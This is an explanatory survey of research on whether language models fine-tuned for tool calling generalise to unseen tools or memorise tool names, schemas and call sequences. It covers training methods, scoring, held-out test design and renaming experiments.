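# Do fine-tuned language models generalise to unseen tools or memorise tool names and schemas?

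## How models are trained to call tools, and what they might memorise

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot consult a live database or run a program on its own, so developers connect it to tools. A tool, also called a function or an API, is code outside the model that the model can call. The model writes a short structured request, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers use tools to connect models to search engines, calculators and company databases.

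Models gain some of their ability to call tools in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, including a lot of program code. Developers often then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case tool calls. Fine-tuning usually raises scores on the tools in the examples, but it is less clear what the model has learned. If it works from the definition of whichever tool it is given, it should cope with tools it has never seen. But it may have learned to match certain requests with certain names and formats, and then it will fail once somebody renames, replaces or revises a tool.

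### One call from start to finish

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a sandbox: a database of places in Beijing, with random strings for place names, and twelve tools for querying it. One tool gives the price of an adult ticket. Its schema, the structured definition that the model receives, has these parts:

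| Part of the schema | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` |
| Description | "Calculate the discounted adult ticket price (0.5x) by POI name. Requires mode=1." |
| First parameter | `name`: a string, required, with no description |
| Second parameter | `mode`: an integer, required, described only as a verification code |

POI stands for point of interest, and "0.5x" means the tool returns half the full price. The names of the tool and its parameters are identifiers, distinct from the descriptions.

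Suppose a user asks what an adult pays at a place called bighkttn. The software sends the model this query together with the toolset, meaning the schemas of all the tools on offer. Application programmers usually supply the schemas separately from the conversation, but, as the overview *How LLMs are trained for function calling* explains, the model itself receives everything as one long stream of text. It then writes a call:

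`{"tool": "get_adult_cost_by_name", "args": {"name": "bighkttn", "mode": 1}}`

Markers around the call alert the software, which stops the model, runs the function and appends the result, a discounted price of 41.5. The model uses that number in its answer. (The values come from a run that Lv and colleagues print, in which the tool bore a random name.)

Many queries need more than this. If the user wants the full price, the model must divide 41.5 by 0.5 to get 83. If the user supplies only a phone number, the model must first call `caller_id_lookup` to turn the number into a name and then call the ticket tool, which accepts only a place name. Nearly 40% of the tasks in the sandbox take three steps or more. When no tool fits, *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats an empty list as the correct output.

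### Fine-tuning methods

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) describes a training example as a toolset, a query, the correct tool, and the correct call with its parameter names and values. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the correct call. Training lowers the average of −log π(*a*|*h*), where π(*a*|*h*) is the probability the model gives to the correct next step, *a*, given all the text so far, *h*. This quantity falls as that probability rises.

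The training loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct call, whatever the source of that confidence, and this causes most of the later difficulty. If the ticket tool has the same name, description and mode throughout the training data, a model that works out the call from the schema can reach the same loss as one that has only learned to associate "adult ticket" with `get_adult_cost_by_name`. The training objective therefore does not favour the first model.

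Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the reference answer with a reward. The model tries different calls, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of this literature uses, the model makes several attempts at the same query, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Lv and colleagues used eight attempts per query and a reward weighted 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. Developers often use SFT and RL in sequence. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), for instance, describes SFT on about 58,000 planning and selection examples from ToolBench, a public tool-use dataset, followed by GRPO on the resulting model. RL exposes the model to the results of bad calls, but it does not by itself remove the ambiguity between memorising a tool and reading its schema, because a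 remembered call earns the same reward as one derived from the schema as long as the tools don't change.

Either method can update all of a model's weights or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one LoRA setting trained 0.63% of a Gemma model's parameters and 1.62% of a Qwen3 model's. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) found that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, which they attribute to LoRA preserving more of the model's pretrained behaviour. LoRA doesn't necessarily prevent memorisation, since some developers use it specifically to store a tool catalogue in the weights.

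### Scoring a call

Researchers can score the call itself or the final answer. For the call, He and colleagues report tool selection, parameter names, parameter values and whether the output parses. Their score for values depends on edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another. A place name with one wrong letter therefore still gets most of the credit, although a database lookup with it would probably find nothing.

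Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the field's standard benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The benchmark compares syntax trees. A program splits each call into function, parameters and values before checking it, so trivial differences in layout do not affect the result. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses the same technique to distinguish a structural match, with the right parameter names, from an exact match of the whole call.

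The same choice between partial and full credit arises in RL rewards. *ToolRL* (2025) adds up three scores, and *GDPO* (2026) gives the full formulas. For a single call, the tool name scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The parameter names score the number of names that appear in both the written and correct calls, divided by the number of distinct names across the two. Each correct value scores 1. If *R* is the sum and *S* the highest possible sum, the reward is 6*R*/*S* − 3, which runs from −3 to 3. For the ticket tool, *S* is 4, with one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and two for the values. By contrast, a baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) gives 1 for a call that matches in every respect and 0 otherwise.

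| Call to the ticket tool | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | ToolRL correctness reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `mode` set to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| `place` written for `name` | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scoring tool selection and parameter names separately helps diagnose errors. A model that picks the right tool but keeps using an outdated parameter name gets full marks for selection and loses marks on parameter names, whereas an exact-match score shows only that the call failed. But when the test tools are identical to those in training, no scoring rule can distinguish a model that remembers the tools from one that reads their definitions.

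### What training could fix in the weights

The most obvious thing a model might memorise is a link between the wording of a query and the name of a tool. A model with such a link will still call `get_adult_cost_by_name` to answer a question about adult tickets after the toolset has changed. Lv and colleagues change the toolset in two relevant ways. The first is to rename the tool `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, so the old call fails. The second, which they call a description trap, is to add a new tool that does the job and keep the old name in the toolset, with a description that now limits it to service fees and forbids its former use. A call to the old tool then runs but returns the wrong information.

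A model could also memorise the format of a parameter. Every correct call to the ticket tool in training sends `mode` as the integer 1. If a revised schema required the string "adult" instead, a model that had memorised the format would still send 1. A model can memorise a tool's behaviour in much the same way. The sandbox's designers changed the discount factor in the description from 0.5 to 0.1, so a returned price of 41.5 implied a full price of 415. A model that still divided by 0.5 would call the tool correctly but wrongly report 83.

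A model might also memorise the order of calls. When a user gives a phone number and asks for a ticket price, the usual sequence is `caller_id_lookup`, then `get_adult_cost_by_name`. In one test, the sandbox reverses the lookup so that it takes a name and returns a phone number. The usual first step is then useless, and the model has to find the place name another way, if the current tools allow one. Finally, a model might memorise the syntax of the call. The models in the sandbox learned to put parameters under the key `args`, but the test instructions ask for `arguments`. The syntax doesn't depend on the task or the tool, so a model could memorise it and still choose tools quite flexibly.

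### A testable meaning for "understanding"

These cases suggest a definition based only on the model's behaviour. A model understands a tool, in the working sense, if its call follows the current description when names, formats or behaviour change. Memorisation means that associations from the training data determine the call even when the current schema requires something else. A model that recalls a familiar tool correctly has made no error if the schema still matches the training data, so a tester can distinguish the two behaviours only by making the schema and the training data disagree.

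Models already know a lot about function names before they are fine-tuned to call tools. The code used in pretraining contains thousands of functions whose names begin with `get_` and end with `_by_name`, so a model can guess what such a function does without any tool-use training. A fine-tuned model should therefore be compared with the untuned model, meaning the same model before the fine-tuning under study. Lv and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. When they replaced one tool name at a time with a random string such as `Tool_r6t7`, the untuned model retained only 74% to 79% of its original accuracy, depending on the tool. It had never trained on the sandbox, so random names must make the task harder even for a model that has not memorised the sandbox's tools.

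The description trap gives a clearer separation. The rate of calls to the old ticket tool rose from 1.60% in the untuned model to 23.35% after 800 steps of SFT, so most of the bias towards the old name came from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still reached the right answer more often in this test, in 41% of cases compared with about 21% for the untuned model.

Relying on names is not in itself a fault. Programmers choose them to indicate what a function does, and in a well-kept toolset the name and the description agree. Sometimes a model has almost nothing else to go on. The ticket tool's `name` parameter, for example, has no description, so a model that ignored identifiers would have to infer the parameter's purpose from the tool's one-line summary. Lin and colleagues argue, however, that names are short and reflect their designers' habits, so the same name can be used for quite different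 functions, while descriptions have room to be exact. Both points seem right. A model that reads schemas well would use the name as evidence but follow the description where the two conflict, and a test for memorisation has to check whether it does so in those cases.

### Two hypotheses

Under the generalisation hypothesis, fine-tuning teaches a procedure (compare the query with the schemas, choose a tool, fill in the parameters) that carries over to tools absent from the training data. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) offers supporting evidence, since Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on that dataset also improved on several outside benchmarks, by up to 25.8% in the precision of tool selection and 18.1% in the precision of the calls. Part of these gains could come from learning to write well-formed calls, or from tool names that resemble those in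 training. The higher scores also don't show what the models would do if a tool's description contradicted a familiar name.

The memorisation hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly stores associations. He et al. conclude that existing models "rely heavily on memorizing tools rather than understanding their use", partly because training only on examples close to the test cases left most of their models worse at choosing tools than before fine-tuning. Such narrow training might also damage a model in other ways, so the result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. *MATCH* (2026) makes the narrower claim that imitating fixed examples generalises poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar argument structures, and proposes RL as a remedy.

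A single model can partly generalise and partly memorise, handling an unfamiliar tool well enough unless a familiar name is also available. After 800 steps of SFT, Lv and colleagues' model retained 95% of its accuracy when `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` replaced the old ticket tool. In the description trap, which offered the same new tool alongside the old name, it retained 50%, compared with 70% for the untuned model.

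## Building test sets with unseen tools and unseen queries

To find out whether fine-tuning generalises, testers usually keep some tools, some queries or both out of the training data, then run the fine-tuned model on them. How well the score measures generalisation depends on what counts as unseen, how thoroughly the testers remove near-copies before splitting the data, which other tools appear beside the correct one, and whether each group of test cases is scored separately.

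### Deciding what "unseen" means

A tool with a new name may do the same job as a tool in the training data, do a new job in a familiar category such as weather, or come from a category or provider absent from training. Tests built from these cases differ greatly in difficulty, so the tester should first choose a criterion for "unseen" and state it with the results.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, held out tools by provider. They generated training tasks from Korean public APIs but left out some platforms entirely, and 31 of their 145 test tasks depend on those platforms. A task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. Fine-tuning their 4-billion-parameter model raised the share of tasks solved by 22.6 percentage points on those 31 tasks and by 15.9 points on the whole benchmark. The 22.6-point gain is only seven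 tasks, so the larger figure doesn't mean much by itself. Still, the model can't have learned those platforms' tools from the fine-tuning data.

Test sets that only partly separate test tools from training tools give weaker evidence of generalisation. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of tool use in several languages, compares two splits, in which 17% and 6% of test examples need an API that also occurs in training. The paper attributes gains on the 6% split to rule learning, although that overlap could still produce a small gain. Scoring the overlapping examples separately would show whether it did.

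The tester also has to decide how much exposure makes a tool "seen". He et al. use a strict rule that an unseen tool may not appear in any training toolset, even as a wrong option. This seems right, since a model repeatedly exposed to a schema during training can learn something about the tool without ever having to call it.

### Removing near-duplicates before the split

Most tool-use datasets are synthetic. A language model writes many queries from the same few schemas, and a lot of them are nearly identical. Splitting the data right away would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so Laskar and colleagues first removed them by comparing normalised queries and tool names. This eliminated more than half of one corpus.

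Text matching misses paraphrases, so testers often also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) used both methods on ToolBench, the dataset that Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) released with *ToolLLM*. All 729 test queries they took from a later, more stable version of the ToolBench tests were in ToolBench's pool of about 196,000 generated queries. Removing exact copies and anything with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a test query eliminated 1,916 items, but 319 of the test queries still had a paraphrase in the pool at 0.90 or above. A threshold of 0.90 removed 11,800 items.

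Removing a query from the pool does not remove its tool if other queries use the same tool. ToolBench labels two groups of single-tool queries "unseen", but all 172 of their correct tools were still in the pool, attached to other queries. To hold the tools out, Chakraborty and colleagues deleted every item that had one of them as its answer or mentioned one by name, which left 90,704 of 194,107 items.

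The difference matters a great deal for a retriever, the separate model that picks candidate tools from a large catalogue. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained ToolBench's retriever without the held-out tools, its recall among the top five candidates fell from 0.696 to 0.330 on new tools in known categories, and from 0.777 to 0.307 on tools in new categories. Training on a random sample of about the same size did not cause a similar fall. All their retrained versions score well below the retriever that Qin and colleagues released. The figures therefore don't correct any published result, but they show how much exposure to the tools can raise recall.

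Another check takes little compute and needs no language model. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on queries and their correct tools, without giving it any schemas. With duplicate queries removed but the tools still in the pool, it chose correctly for 81.7% of the test queries, 23 points more than their best language-model set-up. It scores zero on the held-out tools because it can only predict tools that were answers in its training data. If such a classifier does well on a test set, a language model could also do well there by associating words with tool names.

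Few papers report removing test queries or held-out tools from the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues looked at sixteen methods that learn from ToolBench data and found two whose papers report excluding the test queries, and two whose papers report excluding the held-out tools. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

### Choosing distractors and scoring each group

Distractors are the wrong tools in a toolset. If they have nothing to do with the query, the model can succeed by matching a single word. He et al. make the choice harder by offering the correct tool alongside the four tools whose embeddings are closest to its own. They also add `generate_response`, which lets the model answer without an external tool.

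Close distractors are sometimes correct too. Chakraborty and colleagues had two annotators check 50 of the queries that target held-out tools, and for 10 of them another tool in the catalogue served the request at least as well as the labelled one. A model that picks such a tool is marked wrong, so somebody should check at least a sample of the queries by hand.

If the correct tool is the only new one in a test's toolset, a model could find it by elimination. If all the tools are new, no familiar name can mislead the model, so the test misses the errors that a memorising model is most likely to make. Mixing training tools with several new ones avoids both problems.

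The tester should then score the fine-tuned and untuned models on each group separately. Otherwise, high scores on easy queries can be mistaken for generalisation, as the best-known early results show.

### ToolLLM's three levels

Qin and colleagues collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They use "tool" to mean a service that may offer several APIs, and their 3,451 tools fall into 49 categories. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on this material to make ToolLLaMA, then tested it separately on new instructions for tools in the training data, new tools in a known category, and tools from a new category.

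The table gives percentage pass rates for models using a search procedure that lets them abandon a failed sequence of calls and try another.

| Test group | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, new instructions | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| One tool, new tool in a known category | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| One tool, new category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| Several tools, new instructions | 77.0 | 75.0 | 79.5 |
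| Several tools, new category | 77.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 |

ToolLLaMA's scores don't fall as the tools become less familiar, and Qin and colleagues conclude that it generalises robustly. But ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the study did not fine-tune, also did better on the new single-tool groups than on the known tools, so those groups were probably easier. ToolLLaMA trails GPT-4, a rough baseline for difficulty, by 3 points on known tools, 10.5 on new tools in known categories and 5 on tools in new categories. It may lose some performance on new tools, but the loss doesn't grow as the tools get further from the training data. We would expect it to grow if the model relied mainly on memory.

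Some of the ability came from the tool-use training. Vicuna and Alpaca, two LLaMA models tuned for general conversation, passed none of the tests. ToolLLaMA also did fairly well on APIBench, a separate dataset of calls to machine-learning libraries. Given the correct API, it wrote a matching call in 86% to 89% of cases, compared with 89% to 94% for the best version of Gorilla, a model trained on APIBench. When ToolLLaMA relied on its own retriever, it wrote a matching call in only 17% to 51% of cases, so writing a call to an unfamiliar API was much easier than finding the API.

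The main test was lenient in two respects. First, each model received the APIs used to write the instruction, so it had few to choose from, and there was no reason for them to include a familiar tool from elsewhere. Second, the pass rate included runs in which the model gave up after trying all the APIs and learning nothing useful. ChatGPT judged whether each run passed, and agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time.

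It is also uncertain how completely the new tools were kept out of training. Chakraborty and colleagues found no step in the released code that removes them from the training data. However, the file used to fine-tune ToolLLaMA comes already split, and the code can't reconstruct that split. Their audit mainly concerns retrievers, and they say it does not measure ToolLLaMA's main experiment.

### GenTool's four combinations

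ToolLLM's tests always use new instructions. He et al. vary the query and the tool independently, which gives four combinations. They write an example as (*T*, *q*, *t*, *y*), where *T* is the toolset, *q* the query, *t* the correct tool and *y* the correct call. In *y*₁², the subscript is the query number and the superscript is the tool number.

A small calendar assistant, adapted from an example that He and colleagues illustrate, is enough to build all four. It has three tools:

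- *t*₁, `weekday_lookup`, returns the day of the week for a date.
- *t*₂, `calendar_agenda`, returns the day of the week and the user's reminders.
- *t*₃, `day_overview`, returns the day of the week, the reminders and any public holiday.

There are also three queries:

- *q*₁: Is 14 February at the weekend, and have I set any reminders for it?
- *q*₂: Which day of the week is Christmas?
- *q*₃: What did I want to remember on 3 March?

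Two training examples and four test examples cover every case. (A real toolset would contain more distractors.)

| Use | Query | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | – | ({*t*₁}, *q*₁, *t*₁, *y*₁¹) |
| Training | – | – | ({*t*₂}, *q*₂, *t*₂, *y*₂²) |
| Test | Seen | Seen | ({*t*₁, *t*₂}, *q*₁, *t*₂, *y*₁²) |
| Test | Seen | Unseen | ({*t*₁, *t*₃}, *q*₁, *t*₃, *y*₁³) |
| Test | Unseen | Seen | ({*t*₁, *t*₂}, *q*₃, *t*₂, *y*₃²) |
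| Test | Unseen | Unseen | ({*t*₁, *t*₃}, *q*₃, *t*₃, *y*₃³) |

The combination of a seen query and a seen tool does not simply test recall, because the correct tool can differ from the one used in training. In training, the only tool available for *q*₁ was `weekday_lookup`, which answers half the question. In the test a better tool is available, and a model that has memorised the link from *q*₁ to `weekday_lookup` will choose wrongly even though it has seen the query and both tools before. The same link can mislead the model when *q*₁ appears with the unseen `day_overview`. The model has no memorised link for *q*₃, so that query tests whether it can work from the schemas.

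Scores on the four groups don't necessarily fall as more of the test case is unseen. After training with the GenTool method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right tool in 88.6% of cases when both the query and the tool were seen, and in 92.8% when only the tool was unseen. It scored 91.6% when only the query was unseen and 80.6% when both were. That lowest score has little effect on the overall score of 90.2%, because only 448 of the 7,244 test cases have both an unseen query and an unseen tool.

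Even in that group, the tools are partly familiar. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write weaker versions of existing tools in the same format, and by their description, the training data for this group includes the weaker version of the unseen tool. Similarly, `day_overview` in the calendar example is new by their rule, but it does nearly everything that `calendar_agenda` does.

### A new name does not make a new tool

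A model trained on `calendar_agenda` can handle `day_overview` by treating it as the same tool with a different label. Counting the unseen tools in a test set is therefore of little use unless the tester also measures how closely they resemble the training tools. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026), for instance, sorts its test tools into groups of low, medium and high similarity.

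He et al. plotted test accuracy against the number of related training examples. They computed embeddings for the correct tools in training and test, and counted two tools as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of related examples for seen tools, but first fell and then rose for unseen tools.

Memorisation and generalisation may interact here. One plausible explanation is that a few related examples lead the model to confuse the new tool with a familiar one, while many related examples teach it what such tools have in common and how they differ. If so, a test tool with one or two similar tools in the training data could be harder for the model than a tool with none. But the analysis only compares different tools that have different numbers of similar tools in the training data, and those with many may be common, simple types that any model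 would find easier. A firmer test would keep the test tools fixed, remove similar tools from the training data in stages, and retrain the model after each removal.

Similarity can also affect scores on outside benchmarks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares three training sets with the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. Two of them averaged about 0.06 in similarity to the benchmark, and the paper suggests that such data might not improve scores on it. The third, customised by the researchers, had a similarity of 0.082 and led to better scores. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but an improvement on an outside benchmark may partly reflect training data that resembles it.

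The 0.5 in GenTool, the 0.95 in STUN-Bench and the 0.082 here are not comparable because they come from different embedding models applied to different kinds of text. Anyone setting a threshold should look at pairs of tools just above and just below it.

An early success shows why the distance matters. In *GPT4Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune open models to call 23 image tools, then tested them on eight tools absent from the training data. A call succeeded if the model correctly decided to use a tool, named the right one and supplied adequate arguments. The table gives success rates in per cent.

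| Model | Training tools, untuned | Training tools, tuned | New tools, untuned | New tools, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 12.4 | 94.1 | 26.2 | 90.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 3.2 | 66.4 | 2.0 | 69.9 |
| OPT-13B | 0.0 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | – | 91.5 | – |

The tuned Vicuna-13B reached 90.6% on the new tools, close to GPT-3.5 and 64 points above the untuned Vicuna, so it had clearly learned more than 23 names. But the new tools were similar to the old ones. "Generate 3D Asset From User Input Text" resembles "Generate Image From User Input Text", which was in the training data, and "Crop the Given Object" resembles "Detect the Given Object" and "Segment the Given Object", which were also there. The descriptions of the new tools follow the same pattern as the old ones, opening with "Useful when you want to" and ending with a sentence about the input.

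The arguments were also easy, since six of the eight new tools take only an image path and the scoring accepts any path with the right suffix. The new-tool test has only single-turn requests, whereas the test on training tools includes some longer conversations. That may be why GPT-3.5 and the untuned Vicuna both did better on the new tools than on the training tools.

The result supports generalisation to new image tools with familiar formats. He and colleagues later tested the GPT4Tools model on their own, much more varied tools. It chose the right one in 22.3% of cases, compared with 48.6% for GPT-3.5, although the two had scored almost the same on the eight image tools. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and He and colleagues' close distractors make their test harder. Even so, 99.5% of the GPT4Tools model's output parsed correctly, so the format carried over much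 better than the ability to choose a tool.

### What success and failure can mean

A model can succeed on a held-out tool without reading its description, by guessing what the tool does from a name such as "Detect Face". Holding the tool out of the fine-tuning data does not remove what the model learned from names in pretraining. Chakraborty and colleagues say that their "truly unseen" tools are absent from the data they control but may well have occurred in pretraining.

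A model that succeeds with new tools may still rely on old associations. Lv and colleagues' ticket-price model handled a new tool well until the old name was offered alongside it, so a held-out test with only new tools would have missed the problem. GenTool's tests with seen queries come closer to catching it, because an old pairing of query and tool can compete with the right answer, but the familiar tools in those tests still do what they did in training.

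A lower score on new tools is just as hard to interpret. OPT-13B fell from 93.2% on the training tools to 78.6% on the new ones. It might have memorised the training tools, but it might also be a weaker model that handles any unfamiliar text poorly. The untuned OPT scored zero on both sets, so comparing the two models doesn't show which explanation is right. In other tests, scores may fall because the new tools have longer schemas or more parameters, or because the labels are wrong. Annotators checked 50 queries for Chakraborty and colleagues and found one whose tool couldn't serve the request and 17 others whose tool covered only part of it.

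If the untuned model can do the task at all, its score helps explain why a fine-tuned model does worse on new tools. If the untuned model also does worse on them, the new tools are probably harder in general. If the fine-tuned model is less accurate than the untuned one on the new tools, fine-tuning did some damage, which could be memorisation of the training tools, a habit of writing calls in the training format, or a general loss of ability to follow instructions.

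## Renaming tools or changing what they do

An unseen tool differs from the training tools in many ways, so a low score on it doesn't show which difference caused it. Testers can often learn more by changing one thing about a tool that the model already uses well, such as its name, its description or a rule it applies. If accuracy then falls, that change is probably the cause.

### Changing one thing at a time

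The tester edits the schema of a tool that many of the test queries need, then makes the same edit to the software behind it, so that calling a renamed tool by its old name returns an error. If the edit changes what the tool does, the tester must also recalculate the correct answers. The untuned and fine-tuned models then each answer the same queries with both the original and the edited toolset. Switching off random sampling keeps chance differences in the output from affecting the comparison.

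The examples in this table come from the map sandbox of Lv and colleagues.

| Change | Example | Sign of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | Calls to the old name |
| Small edit | `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | Calls to the old name |
| Random name | `calculate_distance_by_coords` becomes `Tool_a2fb` | Calls to the old name, or to another tool with a familiar name |
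| Familiar name, new description | `calculate_distance_by_coords` now returns only the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, and a new tool does its old job | Calls to the old tool |
| Changed rule | The discount factor for child tickets goes from 0.2 to 0.1 | A correct call, then an answer based on 0.2 |
| Reversed order | A tool that turned a phone number into a name now does the opposite | The old sequence of calls |
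| New call format | Parameters go under `arguments` instead of `args` | Calls that still use `args` |

Keeping a tool's familiar name but changing its description tests memorisation more directly than renaming the tool, because after a renaming the model only has to copy the new name into its call.

### Early tests with random and misleading names

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested xLAM-1B-fc, a small model that Salesforce had fine-tuned to call tools, on tools with random names. They had noticed that such models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. A larger xLAM model, for example, narrowly beat two rivals on the Berkeley leaderboard but scored 76.9 on Seal-Tools, a benchmark of automatically generated APIs, where both rivals scored above 91. The researchers suspected that the models depended on the naming conventions in their training data, so they replaced the tool and parameter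 names in the Seal-Tools test set with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything needed to use the tools, but xLAM-1B-fc did much worse. The score of a model they had trained with randomised names fell far less.

This shows that xLAM used the names, but not that fine-tuning had made it depend on them. Showing that would also require testing the untuned model, the DeepSeek coding model that xLAM started from. Even that comparison would have revealed little here, because the untuned model's score was already so low with the real names that it had little room to fall. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for choosing tools on Seal-Tools was only 16.5, against 90.7 for xLAM.

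Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, varied the names more systematically and added a human control. They took 105 queries and 568 tools and made four altered versions of the test:

- **Slight:** they inserted, dropped or replaced up to a third of the characters in some names.
- **Medium:** they reversed some names or replaced them with random strings.
- **Heavy:** they shuffled the tool names, so that a name could end up on a tool with a different function, or they added required parameters and shuffled parameter names.
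- **Union:** they combined one change to the tool names with one change to the parameters.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the right tool, and the average percentage for three university students. NexusRaven, like ToolLLaMA, is an open model fine-tuned for tool use.

| Version | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | NexusRaven-13B-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
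| Clean | 88.6 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Slight | 88.6 | 77.1 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 76.2 |
| Medium | 88.6 | 84.3 | 69.5 | 59.5 | 72.4 |
| Heavy | 85.7 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 62.4 |
| Union | 85.7 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 43.8 | 56.2 |

The students lost at most three points, so the descriptions still contained nearly all the information needed to choose a tool. Missing information alone therefore can't explain the models' losses of 17 to 27 points in the union version.

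Misleading names lowered accuracy far more than meaningless ones. GPT-4 improved slightly in the medium version, which used meaningless names, but lost 20 points in the heavy version, which used misleading ones. Only half the heavy cases had shuffled tool names, and Ye and colleagues found that changes to parameters hardly affected the choice of tool, so GPT-4's accuracy on the shuffled half was probably close to 40%. The medium version is a weaker test than it looks, though, because the correct tool had a new name in only about a quarter of the cases. Half the cases left the tool names alone, and the other half changed only half of them.

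The GPT models also did worse with slightly misspelt names than with random ones. When the right tool was called `predOict_aTge`, they tended to write `predict_age`, which didn't exist. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's tool-selection errors with slightly misspelt names and 34% of GPT-3.5's. In these cases the model had found the right tool but failed to copy its name, so a wrong name in a call doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the schema.

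None of these results isolates the effect of fine-tuning. ToolLLaMA's performance fell more than GPT-4's in the union version, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues ran every test in the first table on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training. They generated 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples for their twelve map tools. The two sets have the same mix of short and long tasks but use different places, so the model can't have memorised the answers. They trained one copy of the model with 800 steps of SFT, which updated all its weights, and another with 280 steps of RL with GRPO, using comparable compute. With the original toolset, the untuned model answered 29.3% of the test queries correctly, the SFT model 82.3% and the RL model 91.4%.

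Because the models start from such different levels, it matters how one measures the loss. When the distance tool received a random name, the SFT model fell from 82.27% to 60.23%, and the untuned model from 29.32% to 22.50%. In percentage points, the SFT model lost three times as much (22.0 against 6.8). But a model that starts at 29% can't lose much more than that. Accuracy retained allows for this by dividing the later score by the earlier one:

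SFT model: 60.23 / 82.27 = 73.2%

Untuned model: 22.50 / 29.32 = 76.7%

The two models are about equal by this measure. Lv and colleagues plot the losses in points, which makes fine-tuning look more harmful than the ratios do.

The next table shows the percentage of accuracy retained after each change. The researchers edited one tool at a time, except in the last three rows, where the change affects several tools or the whole call format.

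| Change | Tool | Untuned | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Distance | 94.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| | Coordinates | 82.2 | 91.7 | 100.4 |
| | Adult ticket | 102.3 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Small edit | Distance | 96.5 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| | Coordinates | 103.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| | Adult ticket | 99.6 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| Random name | Distance | 76.7 | 73.2 | 96.2 |
| | Coordinates | 79.1 | 83.2 | 99.6 |
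| | Adult ticket | 73.6 | 81.2 | 86.7 |
| Familiar name, new description | Distance | 77.9 | 62.7 | 74.6 |
| | Coordinates | 65.1 | 69.3 | 80.5 |
| | Adult ticket | 70.2 | 49.6 | 70.4 |
| Changed rule | Adult ticket | 95.3 | 83.7 | 101.0 |
| | Child ticket | 103.9 | 93.0 | 101.4 |
| Reversed order | Several | 69.0 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| New call format | All | 108.5 | 99.2 | 101.1 |
| New domain | All | 91.5 | 72.0 | 96.2 |

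Figures above 100 mean accuracy rose. Small differences are probably noise, especially for the untuned model. Its accuracy of 22.5% on 880 samples has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or nearly 5 points when converted to accuracy retained, so the gap between 76.7% and 73.2% is too small to show that SFT did harm in that test.

### New names for old tools

With synonyms in place of the tool names, the SFT model kept 92% to 99% of its accuracy, and it did better than the untuned model for two of the three tools.

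Small edits to tool names had uneven effects. Inserting "the" into the name of the distance tool had almost no effect on the SFT model's accuracy, but inserting "1_" into the name of the ticket tool reduced it by nearly a fifth, more than replacing the whole name with a synonym did. The rate of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17.3%. The description hadn't changed and the new name still described what the tool did, so the model was most likely still writing the old name, much as the GPT models wrote `predict_age`. In this case SFT caused the error, because the untuned model retained 99.6% of its accuracy. The RL model retained 99.5%.

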